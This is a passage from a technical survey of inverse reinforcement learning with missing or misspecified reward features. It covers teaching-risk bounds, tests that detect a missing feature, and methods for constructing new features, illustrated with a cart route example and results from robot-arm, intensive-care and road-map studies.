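Suppose the original site has another route, F, which takes 4 minutes and crosses 50 metres of grass, like C, but also crosses the cycle path three times. The learner cannot tell C and F apart, although their true costs are 9 and 12. A and F have the feature totals that are furthest apart, at a distance of √70 ≈ 8.4. In the cart's own units, before the weights are scaled to length 1, the bound therefore allows a loss of 8.4, but choosing F over C loses only 3. The bound is too high because it uses the distance between A and F, which the learner can easily tell apart.

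The teaching risk also depends on the units of the features. Counting crossings in tenths changes their weight to −0.1 and lowers the risk from 0.58 to 0.07, although nothing about the cart has changed. The bound still allows a loss of 3.1, so a low teaching risk is reassuring only if the distance D is not large.

### When the best policy looks like a mistake

Suppose the true reward gives two features equal positive weights, and the feature expectations of all policies fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. The best policy has feature expectations (0.71, 0.71), on the edge of the disc. If the learner's reward can include only the first feature, a positive weight makes (1, 0) optimal and a negative weight makes (−1, 0) optimal. The truly optimal policy is optimal under the learner's reward only when the weight is zero, and then every policy ties.

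Haug and colleagues prove that, for any positive teaching risk, the best policy under the true reward is not optimal for any reward the learner can express. They assume that the feature expectations fill a solid region with a smooth boundary. At each point on such a boundary, only one direction leads straight out of the region, and a policy with those feature expectations is optimal only for rewards whose weights point in that direction. At the best policy, the true weights w* point that way. If part of w* is invisible to the learner, no reward it can express has weights in the same direction.

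They also limit how bad the best policy can look. For at least one reward of length 1 in the learner's features, its apparent loss is no more than

D × ‖M‖ × ρ/√(1 − ρ²),

where ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M stretches a vector. This goes to zero with the risk. At ρ = 0.1 the disc has a limit of 0.20, though the actual loss is only 0.005.

The smoothness assumption is strong. In a finite decision problem, the region has flat faces and corners, and a policy at a corner is optimal for a whole range of weights. The cart's learner could explain the choice of C only because C is a corner of the triangle formed by A, B and C, and so is optimal for both the true costs and the wrong costs the learner inferred.

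Sometimes no weights on the listed features can explain the demonstrator's choice. Suppose a route G takes 6.5 minutes, crosses 20 metres of grass and avoids the cycle path. Its true total is 8.5, the lowest of all the routes. But on a plot of minutes against grass, G lies inside the triangle formed by A, B and C, so for any non-zero weights, at least one of those three scores better than G. A missing feature can therefore lead the learner to a confident but wrong explanation, as with C, or to the conclusion that the demonstrator is making mistakes, as with G.

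### How the two results fit together

The reassuring result and the worrying one are compatible. The true weights are the sum of a visible part, which the learner can express exactly, and an invisible part of length ρ. So in each state, the reward the learner cannot express is at most ρ times the length of that state's true feature vector. A low teaching risk therefore implies a low representation error, provided the features are not large.

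The representation error can be zero even when the teaching risk is not. Suppose a site has exactly one crossing for every ten metres of grass. The learner can then express the true reward by doubling the penalty for grass, so the representation error is zero. The teaching risk is still 0.58, because it does not depend on which features occur together. The representation error is the more accurate measure at this site. But the doubled penalty would be wrong at a site with grass and no cycle path, and the higher teaching risk would have been a useful warning of that.

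"Graceful degradation" thus means that a small representation error causes a small loss, but the error may still be large. In the five-cell example, the error is 1, as large as the largest reward. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss is 20, which is more than the actual gap of 12.4 between the best policy and its mirror image.

Both bounds also compare the learner with the demonstrator in only one environment. A learner that copies C at the original site loses no true reward there, and its mistake about grass reduces its true reward only at the new site. In practice, a designer cannot compute either quantity, because both require knowing the true reward.

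### Gridworld experiments

Haug and colleagues tested how well teaching risk predicts performance in 20-by-20 grids. They divided each grid into 100 2-by-2 blocks, with one true feature per block and random weights. The learner saw between 1 and 100 random combinations of these features, with five random matrices for each number. It used Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm to imitate an optimal policy. They scored the learner's true value on a scale from 0 (the worst policy) to 1 (the best).

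Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, which supports reading the risk as a measure of how badly a learner could do. But learners often did well even when the risk was fairly high, and Haug and colleagues call their bound "overly conservative". Part of the reason must be that a learner who matches the visible totals rarely ends up with the worst policy that matches them. In the five-cell example, the rewards were arranged so that every policy had a mirror image of opposite value, an arrangement that random weights seldom produce.

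Discounting also affected performance, and at higher values of γ, learners did well despite a high risk. Haug and colleagues explain that an agent that discounts heavily must reach good cells quickly, so it must know where they are. An agent that discounts less can do well if it knows of just one good cell, even a distant one. The bounds do not reflect this, because both the losses they allow and the range of possible values grow with 1/(1 − γ).

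If the combinations in the random matrices have no preferred direction, a learner that sees 50 of them has a typical risk of √(1 − 50/100) = 0.71, and one that sees 90 has a risk of about 0.32. A designer who knows the task would instead try to list the features with the largest weights first, which lowers the risk much faster. Haug and colleagues use the same idea to choose which feature to teach next.

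### Other wrong assumptions with the same symptoms

A missing feature is only one reason the demonstrator might take C. Even if crossings do not matter, the demonstrator would take C if route B was closed that day, or if C's grass came at the end of the trip and the demonstrator gave it only half its proper weight when planning.

| What the learner got wrong | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature list: crossings cost 1 each | 10 | 11 | 9 |
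| Available options: B was closed | 10 | – | 9 |
| Model of behaviour: late grass counts half | 10 | 8 | 6.5 |

The entries are the totals that the demonstrator compares. The demonstrator chooses C in every row, so a learner that assumes optimal choices among all three routes always concludes that c₂ ≤ 2c₁/3, although both true penalties are 1. The designer needs to add a feature in the first case, correct the list of routes in the second, and change the model of how people choose in the third.

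*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes a similar distinction between behavioural misspecification, where the assumed decision model did not produce the behaviour, and statistical misspecification, where none of the functions the learner considers can represent what it needs to estimate. A missing feature is closer to statistical misspecification.

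#### A wrong model of how people act

Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the behavioural model are harmless, given unlimited data. If the model assumes strict optimality, no error is harmless. With a version of the noisily rational model, a designer who only needs a reward with the right optimal policies can get one as long as the demonstrator takes every action with some probability and the most likely action in each state is the best one. If the learned reward has to rank all policies correctly, the only harmless error in this model is a wrong value for the confidence parameter β.

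An error in β only rescales the inferred weights. Villin and colleagues add that the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small error has little effect.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities if the learned reward must have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. Skalse and Abate find this surprising for the discount factor, which researchers often choose more or less arbitrarily. Most of their results carry over to rewards that are weighted sums of features. But these results apply only when the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, so they do not cover a missing feature.

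Researchers disagree about how much a small error in the model of the demonstrator distorts the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to certain demonstrator biases, such as undervaluing the future. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude instead that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward.

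Part of the disagreement is over how to measure the error. The 2022 paper uses the straight-line distance between rewards. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be large between a reward and five times that reward, which rank policies identically, and small between a tiny reward and its negative, which rank them in opposite order. They remove differences in shaping and scale before measuring. The more favourable result also assumes that a single reward fits best and that the fit worsens steeply in every direction away from it. A short feature list that passes a rank check comes closer to meeting that condition than an unrestricted reward does, so the error may be somewhat less of a concern for designers of such lists.

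One remedy is to learn the behavioural model along with the reward, but a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann limits this approach (cited in Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). A learner that infers both from the same data and prefers the simplest combination cannot rule out some combinations that are badly wrong.

#### A wrong set of options

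In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four 20-by-20 grids, with a reward that depended on lava, a goal and the time taken. They measured regret, the true reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong options. The table gives three of the five cases they tested, each with 24 trials.

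| Relation between the real and assumed options | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Partial overlap, the best option is in both | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| Assumed options include all the real ones, and the best option is only assumed | 0.23 | 1.64 |
| Partial overlap, the best option is only assumed | 2.06 | 24.73 |

The median regret was zero in every case, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The worst results came from the last case, where the person's choice can be the worst of the options the robot considers. In one example, both of the person's real options were long and full of lava, and the person took the slightly better one. The robot left out the other bad route and assumed the person could have taken shorter routes with less lava. It therefore concluded that the person liked long trips through lava, which was the opposite of what the person wanted.

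Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since a larger set is more likely to contain something worse than what the person chose. For the cart, though, assuming that a closed route was open produces the wrong penalty for grass. A closed route is in effect a route with an unlisted feature that carries a large penalty, so a designer can correct this error by adding "closed" to the feature list, just as they would add a missing crossing feature.

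## Detecting that a feature is missing

At the site with the cycle path, the cart's demonstrator took route C, and a learner with only minutes and grass as features found a wrong explanation that fitted this choice. The next day, at a site with no cycle path, the demonstrator took a 9-minute paved route instead of a 5-minute route across 50 metres of grass. The true total penalties were 9 for the paved route and 10 for the grass route. If the learner assumes the demonstrator's choices were optimal, it has three conditions on the penalties.

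| Choice | Condition |
|---|---|
| C over B | c₂ ≤ 0.67c₁ |
| C over A | c₂ ≤ 1.2c₁ |
| Paved route over grass route | c₂ ≥ 0.8c₁ |

No positive c₁ satisfies both the first and the third condition, and no negative c₁ satisfies both the second and the third. If c₁ is zero, c₂ must be zero too. That leaves only the zero vector, which would fit any behaviour.

Adding up the choices shows where the contradiction comes from. If the choice of C over B is counted five times, C over A once, and the paved route over the grass route four times, the ten chosen routes take 60 minutes and cross 300 metres of grass in total, and so do the ten rejected routes. Any weighted sum of minutes and grass is therefore equal for both groups, so the choices can all be optimal only if every one is a tie. The rejected routes contain 15 crossings and the chosen routes contain none, but crossings are not on the list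 of features.

The first day alone could not have exposed the problem. Each condition keeps half of the plane of possible penalties, and two halves whose edges pass through the origin always have other points in common. With k weights, it takes at least k + 1 conditions to rule out everything except zero, so a list of fifteen features needs at least sixteen. Further trips by C on the same map add no conditions. If the designer has fixed the signs in advance, the first and third conditions are enough to expose the problem for the cart, but they still come from different days.

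Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2015), in *Inverse Optimization*, give a geometric version of the test for a single choice. If one plots the options by their feature totals, some non-zero weights always explain a choice on the edge of the region they span, and none explain a choice inside it. Routes A, B and C therefore pass, and route G, which lies inside their triangle, fails. Chan and colleagues also measure how badly a choice fails:

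ρ = 1 − (distance to the nearest edge) / (average distance to all edges).

For G, the three distances are 0.22, 0.42 and 0.70, so ρ is 0.50. For a choice on the edge, ρ is 1. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (2018) extends the measure to many observed choices.

### Wrong form, missing feature or careless choice

A contradiction can arise even when the designer has measured everything the demonstrator cares about. For example, a demonstrator might not mind crossings, but have the usual penalties of 1 and 1 and add a penalty of 5 to any trip longer than 4 minutes. The totals for A, B and C are then 15, 13 and 9, and the second day's totals are 14 and 15. This demonstrator makes the same choices, but the designer only needs to add a function of minutes, which are already measured.

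Economists have a weaker test that allows for such cases. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) explains Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem, which determines whether a shopper's purchases fit any increasing utility function, without assuming that the utility is a weighted sum. The purchases fit unless they form a cycle in which each bundle is at least as good as the next and the last is strictly better than the first. The cart's two days contain no such cycle, even if one adds that a route with less of both features is better. Some reward that depends only on minutes and grass therefore fits, such as the one that penalizes long trips. Passing this test does not show that the feature list is complete, since the real cause may still be the cycle path.

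People also make mistakes, and one careless choice can leave the zero vector as the only weights that fit the data. Krishnamurthy lists several ways to measure how inconsistent data are. One is the Houtman–Maks index, the largest share of the choices that are consistent with each other. Applied to weighted sums, the index is 99% if a single mistake makes an otherwise consistent set of 100 trips inconsistent. If the cart's demonstrator repeats the first day's choice 60 times and the second day's 40 times, the index is 60%, because no nonzero weights fit the choices at both sites. Computing the index can be very slow for large datasets.

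When measurements are noisy, Krishnamurthy's detector finds the least slack that makes all the inequalities solvable. It then simulates how much slack measurement noise alone would require, so the designer has to know how the noise is distributed. If the designer raises an alarm only when noise alone would require at least that much slack no more than 5% of the time, consistent demonstrators will set off a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

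*Reward Compatibility* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no test of whether a reward fits with a graded one. For the cart, a natural grade is how much worse the chosen route is than the best one. If the penalties must sum to 1, the best compromise is 0.57 per minute and 0.43 per ten metres of grass. The chosen route is then worse than the best one by 0.14 on each day, or about 3% of the trip's total penalty. By this measure, mild carelessness explains both choices well, even though they contradict each other under the yes-or-no test.

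### Confidence as a measure of fit

The noisily rational model has a confidence parameter, β, which is low when a person's behavior looks careless. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues infer β together with the reward weights. If β is low for every weight vector, they take this as a sign that none of the robot's hypotheses explains the person's behavior.

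This requires a fixed scale for the weights, because behaviour depends only on the product of β and the weights, as Villin and colleagues note. Bobu and colleagues require the weight vector to have a length of 1. It is equivalent to fit the weights without restricting their length and take the length of the fitted vector as β. The following results are for the cart, with minutes and grass as the only features and unlimited trips by a noisily rational demonstrator.

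| Data | Penalty per minute | Penalty per ten metres of grass | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| First site, no cycle path | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| First site, with cycle path | −0.88 | −1.25 | 1.53 |
| The same, negative penalties forbidden | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| First site with cycle path and second site, equal numbers of trips | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The second row shows that, with only one site, the missing feature makes the learner slightly more confident, because the wrong weights reproduce the route frequencies perfectly. Confidence drops sharply only when the weights' signs are known and rule out those values, or when a second site contradicts them. Bobu and colleagues' experiments did constrain the signs, restricting the weights to non-negative values.

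### Three demonstrations with a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on an arm that carries a cup from a shelf to a table. Its three features measure speed, distance from the table, and closeness to a laptop. The robot considers 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and starts with equal probability on all 171 combinations. After each demonstration, it applies Bayes' rule:

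P(w, β | trajectory) ∝ P(trajectory | w, β) × P(w, β).

The second factor is the probability before the demonstration. To compute the first, the robot compares the demonstrated trajectory with 1,500 sampled alternatives.

| Demonstration | Inferred weights | Inferred β |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated, keeps the cup close to the table | The correct ones, with high probability | The highest available |
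| Human, with the same aim | The correct ones, with less certainty | Moderately high |
| Computer-generated, keeps the cup away from a person's body | Spread almost evenly over all 19 | The lowest values |

The robot's list of features does not include the person's body. When β is close to zero, every trajectory is about equally probable whatever the weights are, so a demonstration that fits only at such a β leaves the robot almost as uncertain about the weights as before. That uncertainty keeps it from learning something false.

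Twelve people then guided a real arm. When they tried to avoid the laptop, which was on the feature list, ten of the twelve demonstrations each gave high confidence in the right weights. The other two passed too close to the laptop, and pooling all twelve lowered the most probable β from about 100 to about 1, though the weights were still right. When people instead kept the arm away from their own bodies, a feature missing from the list, β was low for a single demonstration and even lower for all twelve.

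The method failed when the person's starting position changed but the arm's did not. Some people who were keeping the arm away from their own bodies also happened to keep it clear of the laptop, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. This is another case of misattribution that an alarm based on β does not catch. Other people took a short path past the laptop, and their demonstrations produced low confidence. With all twelve demonstrations, β stayed low, although the laptop explanation was still slightly favored.

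A fourth case nearly produced a false alarm, even though the robot's features included distance to the table. People who wanted to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, but the robot's feature added up the distance at every step and so rewarded lowering it immediately. Individual demonstrations therefore looked poor, but all twelve together indicated the right weights with reasonably high confidence.

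### Measuring confidence from a push

A robot that learns while someone pushes it doesn't have time to compare hundreds of combinations, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from the push alone. They check whether the person could have produced the same change in the listed features with less effort.

Let u be the push, with one number for each of the arm's k joints, and let ‖u‖² measure its effort. The person's total cost is the weighted sum of the features plus λ‖u‖², where λ says how much effort matters. Bobu and colleagues assume that the person first decides what feature totals the new trajectory should have, then picks a push that achieves them. Every push in this second choice gives the same feature totals, so the weighted sum cancels and only effort remains:

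P(u | feature totals, β) ∝ exp(−βλ‖u‖²).

Let u* be the smallest push that has the same effect on the features. Approximating the possible pushes by a bell-shaped distribution around u* gives

ln P ≈ −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) ln β + constant.

The first term favours a small β when the person wasted effort. The second comes from normalising the probabilities and favours a large β. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

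−λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + k/(2β) = 0,

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

For an arm with seven joints and λ = 1, a push with an excess effort of 1 gives β̂ = 3.5, and a push with an excess effort of 7 gives β̂ = 0.5. If the robot has a feature for distance from the table, a straight downward push changes that distance efficiently. A mostly sideways push that also lowers the arm a little is inefficient, so the person was probably trying to change something else.

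The value of β̂ depends on λ, which the designer picks, so the robot needs examples to interpret it. Bobu and colleagues asked another 12 people to correct a particular feature and computed β̂ with that feature on the list and again without it. It was significantly higher when the feature was listed (p = 0.0017). From these pushes they estimated how β̂ is distributed in each case. The robot can then calculate p, the probability that a new push concerns a listed feature, and use it to soften the update:

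new penalties = old penalties − α × p × (feature totals after the push − planned totals).

The step size α controls how fast the robot learns. With p = 1 the robot makes the ordinary update, and with p = 0 it learns nothing from the push. Suppose cup angle is not on the feature list, and someone pushes the arm to turn the cup upright, which happens to lower the arm's height total by 2. If α is 0.5, the ordinary update raises the penalty on height by 1. With p = 0.1, the penalty rises by only 0.1.

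In Bobu and colleagues' study of 12 people correcting a robot as it learned, this softened update kept the robot closer to the desired motion than the ordinary update did when a feature was missing (p = 0.001). It made no significant difference when the feature was included (p = 0.9991). The weights also fluctuated less during learning when the feature was missing (p = 0.0025).

Participants noticed less unintended learning with the softened update (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This fits the method's purpose, since a robot without a feature for cup angle can avoid drawing a wrong conclusion about height but can't learn to keep the cup upright. The experimenters showed everyone the desired trajectory beforehand, which probably made the corrections more consistent than they would be at home.

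### Measuring how much information is missing

Benac and colleagues (2026) measure how much is missing, rather than whether something is missing. They look for the smallest change to each trajectory's reward that would make the decisions look optimal. First, they fit one reward function, a neural network, to all the trajectories using only the recorded information. They then freeze that reward and give each trajectory its own adjustments, which raise or lower the reward of particular actions around certain recorded states. A penalty keeps the adjustments few and small. The measure is the sum of the adjustments' absolute values, averaged over trajectories.

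The shared reward should be frozen so that the adjustments account only for what the recorded information could not. The adjustments also have to enter the reward directly. If the model multiplied them by a learned weight, it could make them arbitrarily small and compensate with a larger weight.

Benac and colleagues tested the measure on three simulated navigation tasks, a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, and records of 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, the intensive-care doctors chose no treatment, a drug that raises blood pressure, intravenous fluid, or both. The table shows the share of decisions that the model matched before and after adding the adjustments. For navigation, the share covers only decisions at the places where the hidden information matters.

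| Task and information available | Decisions matched before | Decisions matched after | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden fact, one decision | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, one hidden fact, two decisions | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two hidden facts, two decisions | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy, all but one feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
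| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

The rise in matched decisions is weak evidence by itself, because the adjustments are tailored to each trajectory and could in principle encode its whole sequence of actions. The size of the adjustments is more informative. In navigation, it rises with the number of hidden facts, not the number of decisions. In intensive care, adding features that predict little barely changes it, while adding all the recorded features cuts it by more than half. A designer could compare candidate feature lists by the size of the adjustments each one requires.

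Even when the reward includes every recorded feature, fitting the intensive-care records takes adjustments of 5.63. Benac and colleagues suggest that doctors also relied on unrecorded information, such as bedside assessments. But the method assumes that the doctors acted almost optimally, so mistakes and differences in habit would also increase the adjustments. Their size depends on the model's setting for how strictly people follow the reward, so comparisons are valid only when that setting stays fixed. Benac and colleagues add that the localised adjustments may be hard to learn when there are many features.

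### When to trust the alarm

Both noise and a missing feature lower β. Repeated trips can help separate them, because a careless demonstrator still takes routes in the proportions the fitted model predicts. The pooled fit to the cart's two sites predicts route B on 36 of every 100 trips at the first site, but the demonstrator takes it on 9. This mismatch rules out the kind of carelessness the model assumes. It could still come from a wrong model of how people choose, and Bobu and colleagues concede that their method can't distinguish a wrong choice model from a missing feature.

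More data of the same kind may not resolve this. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) draws on Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result to argue that a method must either assume a model of behaviour or learn one from data. Estimating β adjusts only one number in an assumed model. Merker and colleagues use a separate β for each feature, which can show that someone neglected a listed feature, but their method uses a fixed list of features.

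A longer feature list is harder to refute, so it can also hide the fact that a feature is missing. If the cart's designer adds "this corner of the lawn" or a few products of features, some combination may imitate the effect of crossings at every site visited so far. Chan and colleagues' ρ never falls when the model gains dimensions, much as R² never falls when a regression gains variables. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that an unrestricted reward can explain any policy that gives every action nonzero probability, so no such policy could reveal a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues regard this as the biggest limitation of their approach. Their solution is to collect more varied demonstrations, since one wrong explanation is less likely to fit them all.

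The threshold for β also needs calibration. For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues recommend setting it with a few simulated trajectories like the three above, because only relative values of β matter. For pushes, they use recordings in which the experimenters knew what people were trying to correct, a step they could not yet automate. Both procedures require the designer to produce examples of behaviour driven by an unlisted feature, and a threshold tuned on obvious examples may miss subtler ones.

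A low β does not identify the missing feature. Benac and colleagues' adjustments at least show where the problem occurs. In the chemotherapy simulator with only time recorded, they cluster around months 3, 9 and 22, where the first phase predicts treatment poorly, so an analyst would know which decisions to ask doctors about. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside someone should stop and ask for clarification, while one that receives an occasional push might ignore it and carry on. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot updates its weights as usual when the estimate of β is above a threshold, and starts to learn a new feature when it is below.

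## Building new features from data

When the listed features cannot explain the demonstrations, an algorithm can try to extend the list on its own. The designer supplies components, which are simple measurements that may or may not matter, and the algorithm combines some of them into features. For the cart, the components might include "on grass", "raining", "on a slope" and "under trees". The designer no longer has to think of the right combinations, but still has to supply every component they require.

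### Growing features on a tree

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents an algorithm that alternates between two steps to build features with a regression tree, which predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no tests.

1. Find a reward for every state that makes the demonstrated actions optimal and stays as close as possible to a weighted sum of the current features.
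2. Grow a tree that predicts these rewards from the components. At each branch, split the states on the component that leaves the rewards within each group most alike. Each leaf of the tree becomes a feature, equal to 1 for the states that end up there and 0 for all others.

In step 1, the method lets the reward differ from what the current features can express where the demonstrations require it. In step 2, it searches for components that explain those differences.

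A tree that splits on "on grass" and then on "raining" has three leaves: pavement, dry grass and wet grass. A weight of −1 on wet grass and zero on the other two represents the demonstrator who minds grass only when it is wet, so nobody has to add the product of grass and rain as a feature by hand.

Levine and colleagues tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway where the car has four speeds. Their "lawful" demonstrator drives fast but not in the right lane, and their "outlaw" drives fast except near police cars. Both rules combine speed with another component, and the list of components also includes many irrelevant ones. The table compares the learned policies with the demonstrators by average speed and by the distance between their feature expectations.

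| Policy | Lawful: moves mispredicted | Lawful: distance | Lawful: speed | Outlaw: distance | Outlaw: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0% | 0 | 2.41 | 0 | 2.38 |
| Features from a tree | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 | 0.027 | 2.38 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 | 0.096 | 1.06 |
| The same with boosting | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 | 0.090 | 1.06 |
| Boosting, starting from one speed component | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 | 0.073 | 2.54 |
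| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 | 0.164 | 1.06 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 | 0.184 | 1.05 |

The car drove at nearly the right speed with features from the tree, but slowed to the lowest speed after a short distance with maximum margin planning. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did little better than chance. The tree method still mispredicted almost a quarter of moves, perhaps because many moves on an open road make little difference. Levine and colleagues chose rules that a weighted sum of the components cannot express, so the comparison shows what happens when the designer's list has the wrong form, but not how often this occurs.

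### Boosting

Boosting is an older way to add combinations, which Ratliff and three colleagues applied to maximum margin planning in 2007. The learner first fits weights to the components. It then trains a classifier to distinguish states on the demonstrated path from states on the path the learner currently prefers, adds the classifier's output as a new feature, and fits the weights again. Arora and Doshi reproduce an example with overhead images. The original method gave the map a uniformly high cost, while the boosted version was much better at following paths people had drawn.

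On the highway, boosting did not help. Levine and colleagues explain that the irrelevant components overwhelm the first fit and that boosting cannot remove them. They therefore tried starting with one component and letting the classifiers add the others. Starting from the indicator for the lowest speed, which they knew to be relevant, the learner matched the lawful demonstrator's average speed exactly. But the car sometimes sped in the right lane, and the outlaw version often sped near police cars. Starting from the indicator for the middle lane gave an average speed of only 1.50 in the lawful task. Levine and colleagues suggest that boosting does worse because each classifier considers only two paths, whereas step 1 of their method considers every state.

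### Bayesian selection of logical rules

The tree method's leaves never overlap, so each state has exactly one active feature. The method also assumes that every demonstrated move is optimal, so it has to find features that explain the demonstrator's mistakes. Choi and Kim's *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) relaxes both restrictions. Its features are rules that combine components with AND and NOT, any number of rules can apply to the same state, and a version of the noisily rational model allows for mistakes.

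Before seeing any data, the method gives higher probability to rewards that use few components and few rules. It then makes many small random changes to a candidate reward, such as adding a component to a rule, negating it or adjusting a weight, and keeps or rejects each change based on how well the result fits both the demonstrations and this preference for simplicity. It averages the rewards it passes through to get the final estimate.

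Choi and Kim tested this on a grid of coloured objects. The true reward was 1 near objects of both colour 1 and colour 2, −2 near objects of colour 1 only, and 0 elsewhere. Their method learned a better reward than the tree method, with four features instead of 21. Two of the four features include colour 3, which had no effect on the true reward, so a preference for short rules reduces the number of irrelevant components but doesn't remove them all.

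Choi and Kim also used 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis on a map of 20,531 road segments. The method predicted 48.7% of the distance correctly, compared with 46.9% for a similar Bayesian method that used the components as they were, and 42.8% for maximum entropy. The learned rules are easy to read, and the largest penalty is on hard left turns. Motorways and roads with speed limits above 40 miles per hour also carry penalties, which Choi and Kim attribute to the trips being short, at 2.27 miles on average. Since trip length is not among the components, the learner would apply the same penalties to long trips.

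### Rewards without a weighted sum

In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, gave up the weighted sum altogether. They assume only that states with similar features have similar rewards. A Gaussian process expresses this as a covariance between the rewards of two states with features x and y:

k(x, y) = b × exp(−½ Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²),

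where b is the overall variance and λᵢ is the relevance of feature i. If two states differ by 2 in one feature and agree on all others, a relevance of 1 gives their rewards a correlation of 0.14, so they can be very different. A relevance of 0.01 gives a correlation of 0.98, which makes them nearly equal. The learner fits the relevances and the rewards together, with penalties for complexity that push most relevances towards zero.

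Levine and colleagues tested each learned reward on the training highway and on new roads. With features in discrete bins, the new method did only modestly better than maximum entropy and the tree method on the training highway, but much better on the new roads. The earlier methods had found rewards that worked on the training highway but relied on the wrong features. On the grid of coloured objects, where the demonstrations contained mistakes, the tree method learned an overly complex reward that made those mistakes optimal.

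Levine and colleagues say they chose tasks that are hard for weighted sums, and that maximum entropy should do about as well when the designer already has good features. The Gaussian process also extrapolates differently from a weighted sum. A weighted sum makes 200 metres of grass twice as bad as 100, even if nobody has driven that far on grass. The Gaussian process predicts a reward near zero for any state unlike those it was fitted to, because the covariances in its formula all approach zero. Since the cart's rewards are otherwise negative, completely unfamiliar ground would look better than any known path. Levine and colleagues suggest using the model's uncertainty estimate to avoid such states.

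More recent methods produce reward functions that people can read. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) selects a small set of features from polynomial terms, such as squares and products of the measured quantities. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write reward functions as code, which the designer can inspect, and to improve them through an evolutionary search guided by the demonstrations.

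Arora and Doshi note that methods like these apply only where the components can express the reward. If nobody records where the cycle path runs, no combination of grass, rain and slope will measure crossings of the path.

### A weight for every road segment

A learner can also account for unmeasured properties of roads by giving each road segment its own weight, as Ziebart and colleagues did in Pittsburgh. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) compares this approach with a weighted sum and a neural network that use only listed features, on a road network with 200 million states. The features include predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. The weighted sum has 3,900 weights worldwide, the neural network has 144,000, and giving every road segment its own weight takes 360 million. As in the Pittsburgh study, a penalty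 keeps a segment's weight near zero unless enough trips support it.

The table gives the share of routes that each reward predicted exactly in nine metropolitan areas. All the learned rewards started from a baseline of travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

| Reward | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Hand-tuned baseline | 42.7% | 44.8% |
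| Weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One weight per segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Network and segment weights | 50.3% | 55.6% |

For cars, replacing the weighted sum with a network gained less than one percentage point, while giving each segment its own weight gained almost four. A network can only recombine the listed features, but a segment's weight can capture anything specific to that segment. Missing or incorrect measurements therefore seem to have mattered more than missing combinations of features. But the network was small, with two hidden layers of 18 units, and a larger one might have found more.

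Worldwide, the combined reward predicted 49.6% of car routes exactly, up from 42.8% for the hand-tuned baseline. The overlap between predicted and actual routes rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some of the agreement may reflect routes the app had suggested to them.

The largest segment weights often exposed errors in the map. In Nottingham, the data marked a road as private property because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed and people drove through. The learner gave that segment a large positive weight, which cancelled the mistaken penalty. In Spokane, the data marked a stretch with flexible posts across it as drivable, and the learner gave it a large negative weight. Like Benac and colleagues' adjustments, these weights show where the listed features fail, and a person can often tell why by looking at the place.

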